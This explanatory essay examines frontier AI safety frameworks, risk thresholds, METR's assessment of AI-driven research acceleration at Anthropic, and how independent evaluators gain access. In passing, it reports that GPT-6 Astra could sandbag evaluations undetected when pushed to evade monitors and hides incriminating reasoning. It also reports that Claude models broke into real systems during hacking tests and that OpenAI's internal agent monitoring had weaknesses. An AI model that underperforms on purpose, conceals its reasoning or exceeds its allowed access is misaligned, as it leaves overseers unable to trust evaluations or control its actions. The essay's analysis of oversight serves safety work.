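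Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must explain how the developer sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessment and say to what extent outside evaluators took part. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has similar aims.

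Neither the EU nor California specifies what time horizon is too long or which autonomy tests developers must run. California mainly requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so the quality of those frameworks matters a great deal. Anthropic uses separate documents for legal requirements that differ from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so breaching the policy doesn't necessarily break the law.

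### Are the thresholds too vague?

Critics complain that nobody could tell when a model had crossed some of these thresholds. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* points out that OpenAI's framework doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several" months. It adds that by the time a fivefold acceleration had lasted several months, about three years of progress could have happened. It proposes a halt when METR's 50% time horizon, measured by an independent body, passes two months.

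Two months of full-time work is about 330 hours, which is three doublings from a horizon of 40 hours, or about 11 months at the current rate. A trigger stated in hours would look much clearer than it is. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from about 7 to 14.5 hours depending on the analysis, and a change in the suite of tasks could easily cause a fixed threshold to be reached at the wrong time.

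Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024 for a similar reason. It said such tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and that the most accurate tests change frequently. The company also abandoned a fixed sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the right size. It admits that its automated R&D threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

This is a fair defence of flexible judgment, but the company exercising that judgment has the most to gain from a release. A reasonable compromise would use a precise number to trigger a fuller investigation and leave the final decision to a broader assessment. METR's 2024 advice to pause and build better tests was close to this. A vague threshold can also have real effects. OpenAI's definition of Critical doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", but the company still paused work on Astra before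 it was sure the model met the definition.

### Moving the line

Developers have repeatedly changed their rules as their models improved. Anthropic downgraded its replication threshold, and in February 2026 it dropped its pledge to stop training if it couldn't be certain of safety beyond a set level. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had once ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical review, argues that Anthropic broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

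Anthropic's defence is that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The argument is serious, but any company in a close race could use it to excuse almost any release. As a partial check, Anthropic requires its board and an independent trust to approve the risk report, along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy, if a decision to proceed depends heavily on the argument that rivals pose similar risks anyway.

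Some revisions correct the first thresholds, which were guesses about models that didn't exist yet. It would be foolish to keep a threshold that everyone agreed was wrong. Revisions can also make the rules stricter. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rewrite came with stronger monitoring and safeguards earlier in development.

When a developer changes a threshold, outsiders need a way to tell whether it is fixing a mistake or weakening its commitment. Anthropic publishes a list of changes with each version of its safety policy, which helps, but a new version can take effect the day it is published. California requires developers to justify material changes within 30 days of making them. It would be more useful if developers also reported, for a year or so after a change, whether each new model would have crossed the old threshold.

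### Ruling risk in and ruling it out

A low score reduces the chance that a model is dangerous but can't remove it. Suppose evaluators initially think there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous. Their test catches 70% of dangerous models and never gives a false alarm. If the model passes as safe, the chance that it is dangerous falls to

(0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

That is a large improvement, but the chance is still far above a tolerance of 0.1%. Three independent tests of the same quality would bring it down to about 0.7%. Real tests are rarely independent, because one weak scaffold or a model that deliberately underperforms can spoil all of them.

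Developers can respond by putting the burden of proof on showing that a model is safe. OpenAI took this approach with Astra, acting because it could not rule out a Critical ability. Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed a model under existing safeguards only if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This approach causes more false alarms, which can delay useful models and burden honest users. As models improve, there will be more abilities that developers cannot rule out, so the approach will increasingly require safeguards whatever the tests find.

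Low scores can still justify a release when the gap is wide and several kinds of evidence agree, as they did for GPT-5. METR relied partly on reading GPT-5's reasoning to check that the model wasn't holding back, but that kind of evidence has become weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found this only under adversarial conditions, and its other tests suggest that Astra is better behaved than Sol. Even so, evaluators who want to argue from a low score now need better ways to check that the model was trying.

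## Who should run the evaluations, and what must they be able to see?

A developer holds most of the evidence about its own model, including training records and logs of internal use. It also has the most to gain from a reassuring result. Governments and independent groups don't profit from a release, but they usually see only what the developer shows them.

| | Developer | Government institute | Independent group |
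|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Everything, including weights and training records | What the company agrees to share | What the company agrees to share |
| Expertise | Knows the model and its training best | Can use secret intelligence about attackers | Can specialise in evaluation and compare companies |
| Time | Can test throughout training | Often a few weeks around a release | The same, or months if the company lets evaluators in |
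| Independence | Profits from the release | No stake in sales, but subject to politics | No stake in sales, but needs the company's cooperation |
| Freedom to publish | Chooses what to disclose | Has to protect state and company secrets | Depends on its agreement with the company |

Time limits how much outsiders can learn. AISI described three tiers of testing, with a worrying result at one tier leading to the next. Automated tests take a few days, tests with some manual work take one to two weeks, and the deepest tests, with teams of experts, can take several weeks. An evaluator who gets a model ten days before release may find something alarming and have no time to investigate it. AISI also thought the science was too immature for outside evaluators to certify a system as safe.

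Preparing to share records with outsiders can reveal problems even before the outsiders read them. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, staff gathering material for METR came across transcripts the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

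### Measuring a company's pace

METR's assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic, published in November 2026, shows what evaluators can do with much deeper access. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up AI development, which it couldn't determine from task scores alone. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, and even a harder test would measure only what an agent can do on a task. A company's pace also depends on how long experiments take and whether people use agents on the most important work. OpenAI's data on delegated tasks come closer to measuring acceleration, but they don't show whether the next model will arrive sooner.

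Simpler records of productivity can mislead too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain.

Staff surveys have similar problems. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that a survey of employees provided little evidence about the risk from automated research. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

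For the November assessment, METR therefore combined company records with interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the work at about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, with around fifteen interviews. The records covered training methods, computing power, forecasts for a future model and benchmark scores for unreleased models, according to METR's description, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

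Records can show that progress has sped up, and interviews can help explain why. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, but they saw "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

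### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

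The estimate depends on which models METR includes. Mowshowitz reports that an earlier figure of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when METR added recent internal models, and that the results for public models alone could be explained by a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Across all the alternative analyses, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

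Lewis also points out that no measure of AI has a natural unit. If points on the index are easier to gain near the top of the scale, steady progress will look like acceleration. Separate measures of progress could help rule this out. METR saw some, including estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms were improving, but could not publish them.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and progress without it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

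Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by far more than a factor of two. Suppose that in a normal year, larger training runs and better methods each contribute a factor of three to Anthropic's ninefold rise in effective compute. If training runs still contribute only a factor of three to the 81-fold rise of a double-speed year, better methods must contribute a factor of 27. That is three cubed, so methods must improve three times as fast as in a normal year.

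Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and computing power matter equally, and computing power stays the same, the speed of research rises with the square root of labour:

speed of research ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

Tripling the speed then takes nine times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty with a range of four to nine, then raises the estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve. This is close to Cotra's estimate but adds little evidence for it, since METR has found self-reports of this kind unreliable.

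Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes the assumption about computing power. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computers to test them. In the formula above, tripling both labour and experiment compute also triples the speed, but labour then accounts for only half of the gain. On this basis, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. METR's finding about training compute doesn't resolve the objection, because experiment compute is a separate input.

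I would not treat either share as settled — the two calculations also divide the credit differently.

 If Anthropic bought more computers because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the gain too.

### Had Anthropic crossed its own threshold?

Readers of the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report could not have known how close the company's estimate was to a doubling of the pace of AI progress, one of the thresholds in its safety policy. That version said that AI was making Anthropic's research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, and although it thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97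 from one of the indicators in the private version.

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it had already done so, because METR's report points both to a doubled pace and to automation as the main cause. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

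Cotra's conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report. The estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold, and its interval extends well to either side of it. The policy's criteria also include further acceleration over the next year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this, but Anthropic redacted the details. For an early warning, the difference between 1.9 and 2.1 shouldn't matter much, because waiting for proof would delay the warning.

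### What readers can check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR reported that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". A table lists the kinds of evidence METR could not describe, such as intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks.

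Outsiders can therefore argue about the index and the 1.9, but they can't check METR's reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another group of experts might have read it differently.

Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. This is a sound reason, especially for people who fear rapid progress, but the information is also commercially valuable. A government institute could read the full evidence in confidence and publish its own conclusion. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the evidence.

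METR had much less access for its October review of another part of the August risk report. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and alignment training.

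They were much more critical of the evidence, which they called "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples missing from the public version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their agreement therefore provides little reassurance about stronger models, because limited capability will no longer be a good argument that the risk is low.

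### Evaluators inside the companies

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team what its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) calls "employee-like access". The six people can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, on company hardware and in its offices, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

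OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed. A delay can matter as much as a redaction, because a warning published after a release can't affect the decision to release.

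Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because bank supervisors have legal authority, while Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and is too close to the people it evaluates. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

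The November assessment gives this criticism some support. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR took no payment but accepted free tokens, and it noted that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

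Gyges is right that METR can't compel Anthropic to do anything, but METR can still inform the public. It published a finding that made Anthropic's August statement look too reassuring. A legal right to access would make evaluators less dependent on the companies' goodwill.

### Testing before internal use

Testing before release can protect the public from misuse by customers, because they don't have the model yet. But it comes too late for harms that can start inside the company, such as sabotage by an agent, theft of the weights or a rapid acceleration of AI research. In July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model, which its *Risk Report* (2026) calls Model 2, was unreleased. It was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, and outsiders who tested only public models would have missed it.

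Evaluators have begun to study AI companies' internal use of agents directly. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risks from these agents for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found some. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

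A developer may create many versions of a model during training, and staff may start using one before anybody considers it finished. The developer can't run a test that takes several weeks on every version before staff use it. AISI suggested testing at points where risk is likely to rise, such as when a model in training first exceeds the previous best on general benchmarks. The developer could run quick automated tests at that point, restrict what the new model may do inside the company, and lift the restrictions after deeper tests.

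Anthropic's August report includes a review process for models before internal deployment, and OpenAI restricted internal work on Astra while it was still in development. Each company decides when its review or restrictions begin. Embedded evaluators could check that decision if their agreements gave them notice of each new model and access to it before staff started using it widely.
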